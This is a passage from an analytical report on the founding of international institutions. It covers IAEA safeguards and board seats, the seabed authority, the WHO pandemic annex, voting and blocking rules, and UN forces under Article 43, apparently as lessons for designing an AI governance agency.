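Safeguards are the checks meant to stop a country from using civilian nuclear material for military purposes. They grew stronger during the drafting. The August 1955 draft provided for some inspection but did not list it among the agency's functions, while the 1956 text required the agency to set up a safeguards system. Inspectors could go anywhere at any time as needed to account for the material, and the agency could approve reactor designs and demand records. If a state broke the rules, the agency could stop helping it and ask for the material back, but had no means of taking it.

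The weakness of these powers was that a state did not accept safeguards just by ratifying the Statute. It accepted them only when it took help from the agency, or when it asked the agency to monitor its activities or a deal with another country. The nuclear powers did not need help, so they could expect never to be inspected. India and several other countries compared this arrangement to colonialism.

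India objected most strongly to a clause that let the agency decide what happened to the plutonium produced in the reactors it safeguarded. On 19 October 1956, the day the conference was due to end, Goldschmidt and a Swiss colleague proposed that a country could keep the plutonium it needed for research and for reactors it already had or was building. Washington asked for 48 hours, and all sides accepted. Bechhoefer and Stein thought that, with the technology of the time, the concession would exempt very little material, which may be why supporters of the clause could agree to it.

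The narrow mandate grew only after states negotiated another treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which came twelve years after the Statute, required its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The recognised nuclear powers remained exempt. Researchers who use the IAEA as a model for an AI agency should therefore specify whether they mean the agency as it was in 1957 or as it became after the 1968 treaty.

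### The seabed mandate of 1982 and its revision

The founders of the International Seabed Authority gave it a strong mandate by outvoting the states that had the money and technology to carry it out. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea created the Authority to manage mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Developing countries held a large majority in the negotiations, and they wanted a share of what most governments had agreed to call the common heritage of mankind.

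Under the 1982 text, a company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal value, and the Authority would keep one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine. Private miners might have to sell the Enterprise their technology, and the Authority would limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a review conference could change the system, and three quarters of the members could make the changes binding on the rest.

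The conference adopted the Convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4. The United States voted against it, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union were among the 17 states that abstained. Several industrial states passed their own seabed mining laws. The Convention gained its sixtieth ratification only in November 1993 and was due to enter into force a year later. Almost all the ratifications came from developing countries, so the Authority was about to open without most of the states that could pay for it or had companies able to mine.

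The UN Secretary-General had begun informal talks in 1990 to prevent this, and in July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote the mining rules. It removed the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise, which would have to start with joint ventures on commercial terms. It also cancelled the million-dollar annual fee for miners and the review conference's power to bind a minority, and guaranteed the largest economy a seat on the Authority's council. It kept the common heritage principle and the reserved sites.

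Germany joined the Convention in 1994, Japan, France and China in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. The United States, whose objections had shaped much of the revision, signed the 1994 agreement but has never ratified it or joined the Convention. A Senate committee approved both in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela, which voted with the United States against the Convention in 1982, have not joined either.

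The revision brought in nearly all the industrial states that had stayed out, but circumstances helped. By 1990 metal prices had fallen and commercial mining looked decades away, so developing countries were giving up income they were unlikely to receive soon. The Cold War was also ending, and many governments had lost their enthusiasm for state-run companies. The mandate would probably have been harder to cut if it had been about to bring in a lot of money.

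### The missing annex to the Pandemic Agreement

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) took the framework route after Covid-19. On 20 May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO calls legally binding, though it doesn't bind anyone yet. They had put off its most contested part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. Under the annex, countries that detect a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

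Governments can't sign or ratify the treaty until they finish the annex, as Africa Global Village reported in *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). Sixty states must then ratify. Postponing the annex therefore let members adopt a text in 2025 but did not bring the treaty's duties into effect any sooner.

The members missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026, and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the African countries and the European Union brought rival models to the July round. Both models included legally binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by WHO. They differed on where to keep samples and data, the conditions for sharing them, and when a company's obligations should begin.

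The members also disagree about how much of each contract to fix in advance. In December 2025 more than 80 states, many of them African, submitted complete draft contracts. The alternative is for the annex to set minimum requirements and WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer afterwards. Developed countries also want to let people use the genetic sequences anonymously, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. That would help scientists work quickly, but WHO could hardly enforce a contract against a company if it didn't know the company had used the data.

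Developing countries opened the September round united behind binding contracts with drug companies, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). The round ended without consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that members had not even settled the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan writes for an advocacy group that supports the developing countries' position. Some delegations told him they saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake.

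A ninth round ended on 13 November 2026, again without an annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments confirmed May 2027 as their target. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they planned further rounds for January, February and March. So at the start of December 2026, there was still no annex and no state could ratify the agreement.

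The WHO effort has stalled, but it is in better shape than the nuclear talks of 1948 because both sides accept the basic exchange and disagree about how to enforce it. The IAEA's founders also postponed hard questions, but they left them to a board that could decide most matters by majority vote once the agency opened. WHO's members have left theirs to another negotiation among all members, in which any large group can hold out.

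### Signs that the mandate is blocking a founding

A government's written reply to a draft is one of the better signs of how seriously it takes the proposal. In April 1954 Molotov largely ignored the American outline and repeated his demand for a ban. In October 1955 the Soviet government replied to the next full draft with six specific points, on matters such as inspectors, voting on money and the role of the International Court of Justice. A government that proposes amendments is at least considering the body on offer, although it may still be trying to weaken it.

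It is a bad sign if each side demands the other's main concession before the body exists. More drafting won't help unless somebody works out an order of steps that both could accept. In 1947, the experts negotiating atomic control settled who owned uranium in the ground but did not address the handover of the bombs. When talks progress quickly on secondary questions, it is worth checking whether the state that objects most has accepted any of the results.

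A mandate can also win a large vote and still be blocked if the states outside the majority control things the body needs, as they did with the Baruch Plan and the seabed rules. It is more useful to list the plants, companies, data or money the mandate depends on and check how the governments that control them voted than to look at the size of the majority.

An undefined term delays the founding of a body only when states refuse to sign without a definition, as may be happening with the pathogens that the annex would cover. The IAEA, by contrast, opened without a definition of "military purpose" because its members were content to let the board decide what it meant.

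Governments may also fight over the mandate indirectly, by disputing the boundary with another organisation. In February 1947 the Security Council was planning a separate commission on conventional arms, and the United States wanted a clause to keep the new commission out of the Atomic Energy Commission's field. Gromyko called the clause unnecessary but would not accept it. The American representative, Austin (1947), told Washington that this refusal had made other delegates suspicious of the whole Soviet proposal. A government loses nothing by accepting a clause that really is redundant, so a long fight over one suggests that it hopes to move the subject to a body it likes better.

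## Choosing members, board seats and voting rules

Founders make three decisions about who controls a body: which states may join, which members sit on the governing board, and how many votes a decision needs. They can trade one against another. A government may accept open membership if it is guaranteed a board seat, or accept having no seat if major decisions need so many votes that it can block them with a few allies.

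The IAEA's founders settled membership, board seats and voting rules in about two years, but its members have argued about the board ever since. In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew (2026) uses the agency's archives to trace that argument from the first drafts to the 2025 General Conference.

### How the IAEA's founders divided the board

The United States first planned to found the International Atomic Energy Agency with a small group of states. In 1954 it started with Britain and Canada, its closest partners in atomic matters, then added France and four uranium producers: Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal. According to Fischer's history of the agency, the eight meant to agree on a statute and set up the agency before inviting other states to join.

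The eight discussed the board more than any other subject, according to the State Department's history. A few states would supply nearly all the agency's nuclear material for years, and the eight thought it unrealistic to ignore that. They considered giving each state votes in proportion to its contribution, but experts told them nobody could reliably compare contributions of different kinds. They also considered permanent seats for Canada, France, Britain and the United States. But other countries were likely to build large nuclear programmes, and a permanent member might contribute very little. All eight also wanted permanent seats, and eight was too many if the Soviet Union and India were to join as well.

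Their August 1955 draft proposed a board of sixteen. Five seats went to the most important contributors of technical help and nuclear material, five to the main producers of uranium and similar raw materials, and six to members elected by the General Conference. Israel commented that no other major organisation used "so tortuous a method" to choose its governing body.

The group of eight lasted only a few months after that. At the General Assembly in the autumn of 1955, many governments complained that they had no real say in writing the statute or running the agency. The eight promised a full conference and invited Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union to join the drafting. American officials had considered adding Brazil and India a year earlier, because the group had no members from Latin America or Asia, and only Australia and South Africa from outside Europe and North America.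 They had decided against it because eight countries were already a lot to draft a text.

#### The twelve-state formula

The enlarged group met in Washington from 27 February 1956. In a note the previous October, the Soviet Union had objected to a privileged position for any country while asking for permanent seats for the five permanent members of the Security Council. It also wanted a larger board that would include India, Indonesia, Egypt and Romania from the start.

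Governments outside the group had also sent comments. Burma feared that the uranium producers would have a monopoly, and Denmark warned against dividing nations into unequal groups. Belgium, a large producer, replied that there would be no agency without the producers, so they had a right to board seats. India, which was in the group, said a board run by a few industrial countries would recreate colonialism.

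After several weeks the twelve had agreed on everything except the board. An American official named Hall told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that the twelve had put off further meetings in the hope of resolving that question. On 18 April they approved a board of 23.

| Seats | Who could hold them | Holders after the 1957 conference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The members most advanced in nuclear technology | Britain, Canada, France, Soviet Union, United States |
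| 5 | The most advanced member in each region that those five did not cover | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| 2 | Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, in turn, as producers of uranium | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| 1 | A supplier of technical assistance | Sweden |
| 10 | Members elected by the General Conference, at least one from each region except North America | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, South Korea, Turkey |

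The eight regions were based on an Indian proposal. The outgoing board would appoint the holders of the first thirteen seats every year, while elected members served two years and then had to step down for a term. The five most advanced members therefore had permanent seats in practice. Bechhoefer and Stein pointed out that these members would keep their seats for as long as they led the field, even if they contributed nothing to the agency.

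#### The conference of October 1956

Other governments could propose changes to the formula at the conference in New York. The Philippines proposed abolishing the three seats for producers and suppliers, but did not press for a vote. Liberia proposed splitting the combined region of Africa and the Middle East so that each would have an elected seat. The conference rejected this by 31 votes to 15, with 20 abstentions.

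Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for two guaranteed elected seats for the combined region. Mexico warned that Latin America would then make a similar demand. The vote was tied 26 to 26, with 18 abstentions. Goldschmidt recalled that amendments needed two thirds, so with 52 votes cast, the sponsors needed 35 and were nine short.

The twelve defended their draft as a single package. Wadsworth, the American delegate, said nobody could alter one small part without affecting the whole. Homi Bhabha of India said his country could not ask to change the articles it disliked without others doing the same. The critics won two concessions. The fifth annual General Conference would review the statute, including the board, and all six elected places on the preparatory commission would go to African, Asian and Latin American states. The conference then adopted the article on the board by 71 votes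 to 1.

The IAEA kept membership almost as open as the United Nations. Any member of the UN or one of its specialised agencies could become a founding member by signing the statute within ninety days and then ratifying it. Other states needed the approval of the board and the General Conference. In practice this shut out communist China, North Korea, East Germany, Mongolia and North Vietnam. The Soviet Union tried and failed to have China admitted as a founding member, but joined anyway.

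### Why the formula worked, and what it left open

The founding could go ahead partly because the formula guaranteed an early board seat to every state that had to approve the draft. Eleven of the twelve negotiating states had designated seats on the first board. Belgium did not, but it was certain of a seat the following year because no producer could hold its seat two years running. The twelve also made up two thirds of the preparatory commission, which appointed the first thirteen board members.

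The phrase "most advanced" also helped the negotiators agree. Permanent seats for named countries would have forced them to settle on a list for good, and Fearon expects states to fight over terms like that. With this wording, the seats went to the five countries everyone expected in 1957, and other governments could hope to qualify later.

But the drafters did not say how to measure technical advancement. Egypt had argued that countries claiming to be superior should have to prove it. The Statute instead left the judgement to the outgoing board, which included the countries that already held the seats.

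They also left three of the ten elected seats "floating", meaning they were not assigned to any region. A South African delegate later described an unwritten understanding that one would go to Africa and the Middle East and two to Latin America. Not every government felt bound by it. In 1957 Guatemala, Peru and Turkey won the floating seats. Morocco lost, and African states felt cheated.

The last gap was that the Statute named eight regions without saying which countries belonged to each. Some delegations proposed lists in 1956, but the group did not take them up. That omission now prevents the largest reform of the board since 1970 from taking effect.

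### Attempts to change the board

An amendment needs two thirds of the votes at the General Conference and then formal acceptance by two thirds of all members. The General Conference has approved four changes to the board, three of which have taken effect.

| Text adopted | Designated seats | Elected seats | Total | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 1957 |
| 1961 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 1963 |
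| 1970 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 1973 |
| 1984 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 1990 |
| 1999 | 18 | 25 | 43 | No |

The 1961 amendment guaranteed Africa and the Middle East three elected seats. At the same conference, members again failed to elect an African country. The board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, an arrangement that a few members called second-class membership. The Soviet Union wanted a more drastic change, dividing the board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but never formally proposed it.

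Members reopened the question of board seats after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the agency a much larger inspection job. By February 1970 they had eight proposals. The board could not choose, so it sent five to the General Conference without a recommendation. The conference voted 54 to 9 for a 34-member board, over the objections of the Soviet bloc. It also made Africa a separate region and abolished the special seats for uranium producers. Fourteen years after the agency's founding, members could still settle a dispute over seats by a vote, without consensus.

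They then spent 22 years on the next round. In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa had 23% of the agency's members (25 of 109) but only 15% of the seats. Pakistan calculated that countries in the two regions waited more than nine years on average between turns on the board, compared with less than six elsewhere. Britain doubted that a larger board would be efficient, and the United States argued that nuclear technology and financial support should count as well as geography. Every year the General Conference asked for more consultations.

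In the middle of this, the board agreed unanimously and without discussion to add a designated seat for communist China, which joined the agency in 1984. China's seat was easy to agree on because everyone knew who would fill it and the country's importance was obvious. But an extra elected seat raised the question of which region would get it, and every other region could then demand one too.

In 1988 a working group tried to find a neutral formula for dividing seats. It considered number of members, population, nuclear power, research capacity, uranium production and payments to the budget, and concluded that no single measure was adequate. A later group made some progress on a list of criteria but could not agree on how much weight to give each.

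#### The amendment of 1999

The General Conference finally approved eight more board seats in 1999, on two conditions. Two thirds of the members must accept the amendment, and the agency must adopt a list that puts every member in a region. Arab governments refused to have Israel listed in the Middle East and South Asia before a comprehensive peace, so the compromise required 90% of the votes in both the board and the General Conference to approve the list. If all 35 board members vote, any four can block it.

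Nobody has adopted a list. When Mayhew asked officials whether a draft existed, some said even having one would be too sensitive, and others said there were several drafts.

The amendment had 68 acceptances in 2025 and needed 120. The target rises as countries join the agency, and it went up by 24 between 2007 and 2025. The amendment gained only eight acceptances from 2017 to 2025, so it may never reach the target without a deliberate campaign. The board had seats for 23 of the agency's 60 members (38%) in 1957, but it now has seats for about 19%.

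Each regional group also decides which countries to admit, and a country outside every group can't stand for an elected seat. Seventeen members belonged to no group in 2023. Kazakhstan complained in 2021 that it had been trying to join one for thirty years. In late 2024 its supporters suggested that a group that didn't answer such a request should give up one nomination, one time only, but the proposal was not adopted.

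Just before the 2025 General Conference, Kazakhstan nominated itself for a Far East seat that the Philippines had expected to take. After intense bargaining on the conference floor, members agreed that Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would join the Far East group unless somebody objected before the board met in November. Kazakhstan got in, and its threat of an open contest had achieved more in a few weeks than three decades of requests. Mayhew still counted twelve members without a region in September 2026.

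### Open membership, founder clubs and seats by capability

The case for **open membership** is strongest when a body needs nearly every country to join. A country outside an inspection system can host whatever the system forbids, and governments are more likely to respect rules they had a chance to shape. Open membership also brings in more dues. But a majority may adopt terms that the states with the money or technology will not accept, as happened with the 1982 seabed rules.

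A **founder club** can work faster and can leave out states that would join only to obstruct. It suits a task that its members can carry out alone. In 1975, seven countries that exported nuclear equipment started the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate limits on their sales, and they did not need their customers' permission. The IAEA's eight drafters wanted other countries to accept inspections and use the agency's services. They needed those countries' goodwill, so complaints at the General Assembly were enough to make them change their approach. A club that admits more states later must also expect to rewrite its terms. After four states joined the IAEA drafting group, the planned board grew from 16 seats to 23, and the share of elected seats rose from 38% to 43%.

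**Seats by capability** give the states whose cooperation matters most a reason to stay, and they can adapt to change better than a list of named states. But it is hard to choose which capability to use. In 1969 Pakistan argued that if any states deserved permanent seats, only those with nuclear weapons did, which would have rewarded countries for having the bomb. Belgium preferred to count nuclear power stations and fuel plants. A measurable standard like Belgium's is harder to manipulate than "most advanced", but it makes exclusion more visible.

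Founders also have to choose whether to award seats by ranking or by threshold. If the top five states get seats, the board stays the same size, but a newcomer can enter only by pushing out a member that will resist. If every state above a certain level gets a seat, no state has to leave to make room, but the board keeps growing. In 1982, Spain proposed increasing the number of seats automatically as the agency's membership grew. It expected 20 countries to qualify for designated seats in 1983 and 23 by 1987. The United States objected to later plans for a board of 44 because it thought so many members would struggle to reach consensus or act as an executive.

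A body can combine these approaches. The IAEA has open membership and a board that fills some seats by capability and others by regional election. This brought in both the nuclear powers and the developing countries, but it also left later reformers with several principles to appeal to and no agreed way to rank them.

### How many states can block a decision

If a board has *n* members and a decision needs *k* votes, the number of members that can block it is

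n − k + 1

Suppose an AI agency has a board of 21 and needs 14 votes for an important decision. Then any 21 − 14 + 1 = 8 members can block it. Now suppose the decision also needs a majority of the six members that host the largest computing centres, so at least four of the 14 votes needed must come from them. Then any 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 of those six can block the decision, even if the other 18 members all vote for it.

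The table compares this with a veto and with consensus. The last column is based on the assumptions that each member has an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, independently of the others, and that under consensus every member who doesn't support it objects.

| Rule on a board of 21 | Who can block | Chance that a proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 votes | Any 8 members | 96% |
| 14 votes, including 4 of the 6 hosts | Any 3 hosts, or any 8 members | 88% |
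| 14 votes, and one named state has a veto | That state, or any 8 members | 77% |
| 14 votes, and five named states have a veto | Any of the five, or any 8 members | 33% |
| Consensus | Any member | 1% |

A double majority protects the hosts as a group and makes decisions only somewhat harder, while a few individual vetoes make them much harder. But real governments do not vote independently. If the six hosts belong to two rival camps of three, each camp can block a decision, and the double majority may work little better than giving each camp's leader a veto. Consensus, however, is easier to reach than the table suggests, because a government with a mild objection will often stay silent.

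Abstentions can also change the result. If the rule is 14 votes, abstaining has the same effect as voting against. If the rule is two thirds of those present and voting, and six members abstain, ten of the remaining fifteen votes are enough to pass a decision and six votes against can block it. The Working Level Meeting's draft for the IAEA used a simple majority of those voting for most board decisions and required two thirds of the members to attend. On a board of 23, nine states could pass a decision if only sixteen attended.

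A small change to a voting threshold can make it much easier for a minority to block decisions. The Soviet Union asked for a three-quarters majority on financial questions instead of two thirds. With all 23 members voting, that would have reduced the number of votes needed to block from eight to six. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Romania held three seats on the first board, so they would have needed three more votes instead of five.

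Enlarging a board also changes who can block decisions. In 1985 Belgium said that no reform of the IAEA board had any chance unless it preserved the "blocking third". Stopping a decision that needs a two-thirds majority takes twelve members on a board of 35 and fifteen on a board of 44. A group with exactly twelve seats would lose its power to block unless it received at least three of the nine new ones, which helps explain why members bargained so hard over new seats that took nothing from them directly.

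### Seats that nobody has filled

A treaty can set how many board seats each group of countries gets, but the seats stay empty until each group agrees on who will fill them. Reaching that agreement delayed two climate funds.

In December 2011, governments meeting in Durban approved the founding text of the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. They divided its 24 board seats equally between developed and developing countries. They asked for nominations by 31 March 2012 so that the board could meet by the end of April. Some groups could not agree on their nominees in time, and the board did not meet until 23 August.

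Governments had similar trouble with the loss and damage fund, which helps developing countries deal with harm that climate change has already caused. They approved its founding text on 30 November 2023, giving developed countries 12 board seats and developing countries 14, and wanted the board to meet by 31 January 2024. This time the developed countries were slow to divide their seats, and the board first met on 30 April.

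These delays of three or four months were minor compared with the IAEA's quarrels, and both funds still opened. The IAEA's preparatory commission, however, had named the designated members by 14 August 1957, sixteen days after the Statute entered into force. Founders who prefer to leave the choice to groups can let the board start once most seats are full. A group that nominates late then loses some influence but cannot hold up everyone else.

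### When consensus covers the agenda

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the main permanent forum for negotiating arms control treaties. It has 65 members and takes every decision by consensus, including decisions on its yearly agenda and programme of work. One government can therefore prevent the others from starting negotiations.

In May 2009 the members adopted a programme that included talks on a treaty to stop the production of nuclear material for weapons. Pakistan then refused to agree to the practical arrangements for carrying out the programme, such as the timetable, and the talks never began. Pakistan was concerned that India had larger stocks and that a treaty that only stopped new production would make that advantage permanent. The Conference has not negotiated a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

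Supporters of consensus argue that the rule isn't to blame. The Conference completed the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus in 1992, when the major powers wanted an agreement. They also point out that outvoting a government does not make it sign. In August 1996 India blocked the test-ban treaty in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India has still not signed, and the treaty can't enter into force without it.

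That is a good argument for requiring consensus on the text of a treaty. It is a much weaker argument for requiring consensus on the agenda, because a government that loses a vote on whether to start talks can still reject the resulting treaty. Founders can require consensus on the obligations and let a majority decide on timetables, chairs and working groups. A reluctant state would then have to argue against actual proposals, and the others would learn whether any version of the treaty could satisfy it.

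Governments can also negotiate outside the Conference. Canada and other supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did so and had a treaty by the end of 1997, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The treaty was still worthwhile because each country that gave up its mines made some places safer. A treaty on nuclear material would achieve far less without the countries still producing it.

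## Securing forces and money

A board can vote for an operation on its first day, but it can't carry one out until governments supply people, equipment and money. Founders can fix each member's contribution before the body opens, write a general promise into the treaty and settle the amounts later, or ask for help each time a need comes up. Fixed contributions give the body resources from the start, but they also give legislatures specific commitments to object to. A general promise is easier to ratify because nobody yet knows what it will cost. Asking each time is the easiest to agree on because every member can refuse.

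The United Nations chose a general promise for its armed forces, and governments have never turned it into troops.

### What Article 43 promised

The United Nations Charter of 1945 gave the Security Council the power to use force against an aggressor, and Article 43 was supposed to provide the troops. Every member agreed to provide armed forces, assistance and facilities when the Council called for them. Special agreements would set the number and types of forces, their readiness and where they would be based. The Council was to negotiate these agreements "as soon as possible", and each state had to ratify its own. Members had a duty to provide something, but the Charter did not say how much, or what would happen if the negotiations failed.

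The Charter also created the Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives, to advise the Council. On 16 February 1946 the Council told the committee to study Article 43 as its first task. A year later the committee had produced no recommendations. According to the record of the UN Security Council (1947), the British delegate, Sir Alexander Cadogan, complained that the Soviet delegation had held up the work from April to September 1946 and that progress since then was "hardly perceptible". He proposed a deadline of 30 April 1947 for a set of basic principles, saying he had been told that two and a half months should be quite enough. The Council adopted the deadline the next day.

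The committee delivered its report on 30 April. The Council had asked only for recommendations and had not required them to be unanimous, so where the delegations disagreed, they submitted rival texts. This let every government meet the deadline without conceding anything.

### The agreed and disputed articles

The five delegations agreed on 25 of the report's 41 articles. The Soviet Union accepted two more on condition that the others accepted its position on contributions. The delegations disputed the other 14. The United Nations' *Article 43* reprints all 41 articles with notes on what became of each.

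The Soviet Union opposed the other four on nine of the 14. On two more, about bases and the location of forces, France wrote its own version, so there were three rival texts. On the last three, the Soviet Union sided with at least one Western power. For example, China and France wanted members to be able to take their troops back in a national emergency, but Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union refused.

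Agreement on 25 of the 41 articles made the work look closer to finished than it was, because those articles mostly described how the forces would operate once they existed. The forces would be well-trained national units under national commanders. Only the Council could send them into action, and the Military Staff Committee would give strategic direction. The permanent members would supply most of the troops at first. No government could have worked out from these articles how many soldiers it had to send or where to send them.

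#### Equal or comparable contributions

The Soviet Union wanted each permanent member to contribute forces of the same strength and composition. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions; under their text, one country could send mainly aircraft and another mainly infantry.

The UN Security Council's *Hundred and thirty-ninth meeting* (1947) records the argument of Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, on 6 June that the five permanent members had equal responsibility for peace under the Charter, so none of them should dominate the force. The Council could make an exception for a country that could not match the others in, say, aircraft, but this would take a special decision, which any of the five could veto.

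Strict equality would also have kept the force small. Without exceptions, the force could have had at most five times what the weakest of the five could spare of each type. If China could send only one cruiser, the whole force would have had five. Geib (1974), in *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping*, notes that scholars disagree about whether keeping the force small was the main purpose of the Soviet formula. But Gromyko said openly that a small force would be enough now that Germany and Japan had been defeated, and that it would be easier for weaker countries to contribute equally to one.

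The Soviet and American estimates show how far apart the two governments were on size.

| | Soviet estimate | American estimate | American estimate as a multiple of the Soviet one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 125,000 | 300,000 | 2.4 |
| Bombers | 600 | 1,250 | 2.1 |
| Fighters | 300 | 2,250 | 7.5 |
| Cruisers | 5 to 6 | 15 | 2.5 to 3 |
| Destroyers | 24 | 84 | 3.5 |

The United States also wanted three battleships, six aircraft carriers and 90 submarines. It argued that the United Nations had to enforce peace worldwide and so needed a mobile force that could strike quickly at long range. Britain, France and China preferred a smaller force, as the Soviet Union did. One explanation, Geib reports, is that they could not have contributed much to a large one.

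The American figures gave Moscow reason to be suspicious. Because of the veto, the Council could not send the force against any of the five permanent members, so it could be used only against weaker countries. A force with 3,500 bombers and fighters looked large for that purpose, and the United States would probably have supplied many of the aircraft.

#### Bases and rights of passage

The United States, Britain and China wanted the special agreements to include a general guarantee that the force could cross members' territory and use their available bases. France wanted the agreements to list particular bases, with more to follow if an operation needed them. The Soviet Union rejected any mention of bases and wanted a separate agreement with each country on rights of passage.

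Gromyko pointed out that the Charter mentions facilities and rights of passage but not bases. He also argued that a powerful state with troops at a base could put political pressure on the host country. Small countries would be the most exposed, he said, because they had few soldiers to offer and would be asked for territory instead. The Western position had a practical basis, since a force that had to negotiate passage country by country might arrive too late, and any government along the route could delay it.

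#### Where the forces would wait, and when they would leave

The Soviet Union wanted the forces to stay in their own countries until the Council called on them, except in the territory of defeated enemies. The exception covered the occupation troops both sides already had in Germany. The United States, Britain and China wanted to keep forces anywhere they had a legal right to be. France again offered a list of permitted places. Gromyko objected that foreign troops would influence the country they were in even when they had nothing to do for the Council.

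The Soviet text required the forces to withdraw within 30 to 90 days after an operation, unless the Council decided otherwise. The other four wanted them to withdraw "as soon as possible", on dates the Council would set.

The veto made that difference much larger than it looks. Under the Soviet text, troops would leave automatically, and any permanent member could veto an extension. The Western text let troops stay until the Council set a departure date, which any permanent member could also veto. Each side wanted its opponent to be the one that needed the Council's agreement.

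It also explains why the veto did not satisfy Moscow. The veto let the Soviet Union stop the Council from sending troops into action, but it gave no protection against troops who were already abroad and stayed there.

### From the Council debates to the deadlock of 1948

The Council began with the agreed articles, adopting the first four without discussion on 18 June 1947. By the end of the month it had adopted all 25, subject to a final decision on the whole report.

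The Council then reached Article 11 of the report, on the contributions of the permanent members. On 25 June it asked the Military Staff Committee for a provisional estimate of the total force, which arrived five days later. It also asked what "initial" meant in the articles on contributions, and had an answer by 7 July. Members still could not agree. On 15 July the Council adjourned the discussion without taking up the other 13 disputed articles. The subject stayed on its list, but the Council did not return to it. The committee continued its discussions until August 1948, when they also failed.

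The Council asked technical questions about a political dispute. During the debate, Gromyko called the matter of armed forces more political than technical. Moscow could not tell from an estimate of how many bombers the force needed whether American bombers would be based near its borders.

None of the five was likely to suffer much in the short term if the talks failed. Each had its own armed forces, and the United States and the Soviet Union were already organising their defence with allies. Fearon expects long delays when the parties lose little by going without an agreement and its terms would last, and both conditions held here. The growing hostility of the Cold War also made each concession look more dangerous, so the bargaining model is only part of the explanation.

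In November 1950 the General Assembly recommended that members keep units in their national forces ready for United Nations service. It also asked the Security Council to take up Article 43 again, but the Council did not.

### What voluntary peacekeeping replaced

In 1948 the Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, proposed a much smaller force, a guard of 1,000 to 5,000 men to protect United Nations missions and help supervise referendums. He said it would not replace the Article 43 forces or carry out attacks. The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, replied that a guard with automatic weapons and armoured vehicles was an armed force, and that only the Security Council could create one. The guard's small size did not help, because the Soviet Union objected to losing its veto over the force.

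Peacekeeping grew out of an emergency force that the General Assembly created in November 1956 to supervise the ceasefire after Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt. The first soldiers arrived about ten days after the force was created, and it grew to around 6,000 from ten countries. No treaty obliged these countries to send troops. Governments offered units, the Secretary-General chose among them, and Egypt agreed to let them in.

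This method gave the United Nations observers and troops who could stand between two armies that had stopped fighting. It also avoided most of the disputes of 1947. The permanent members did not have to provide equal forces, and the units did not need permanent foreign bases because they came for one mission.

UN peacekeeping did not give the Security Council troops that members had committed in advance, or forces that could readily fight a government that refused to let them in. Egypt asked the UN Emergency Force to leave in May 1967, and war broke out less than three weeks later. When the Council has wanted to reverse an invasion, it has relied on coalitions of willing states under their own command, as in Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1991. Those coalitions depended on a powerful state willing to lead.

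### The Gaza force

The international force for Gaza shows how the voluntary method works when the fighting has only partly stopped and the parties disagree about the soldiers' purpose. A ceasefire between Israel and Hamas began in October 2025 under a plan by President Trump. On 17 November the Security Council adopted Resolution 2803, which welcomed a new organisation, the Board of Peace, and authorised it to set up a temporary International Stabilization Force. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia abstained, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2803* (2025).

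The resolution authorised the force until the end of 2027 but did not require anyone to join it. In it, the UN Security Council (2025) "calls upon" governments and international organisations to look for ways to contribute people, equipment and money. The Israeli research institute JCFA concluded that such wording is mostly advisory rather than binding.

#### A charter without compulsory contributions

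Governments signed the Board's charter in January 2026. *Full text* (Magid) reproduces the version sent with the invitations. In that version, all funding is voluntary, no member has to take part in a particular mission without its consent, and a member can leave at once by giving written notice. The charter needed only three states to take effect, which is easy to achieve when joining commits a state to so little.

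The charter also rewards early payment. Members serve for up to three years, and the chairman, Trump, decides whether to renew them. This limit does not apply to a state that pays more than $1 billion in cash within the charter's first year. Such a state still has only one vote, and the chairman must approve every decision. He can also remove any member unless two thirds of the members object, which would take 19 of the 28 states listed on the Board of Peace's *Members* page.

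Moitra (2026) points out in *The Charter of the Board of Peace* that the Security Council had approved a transitional body for Gaza, while the charter suggests a much broader purpose. The charter never mentions Gaza. A government that paid its billion could not be sure how much of the money would go to Gaza.
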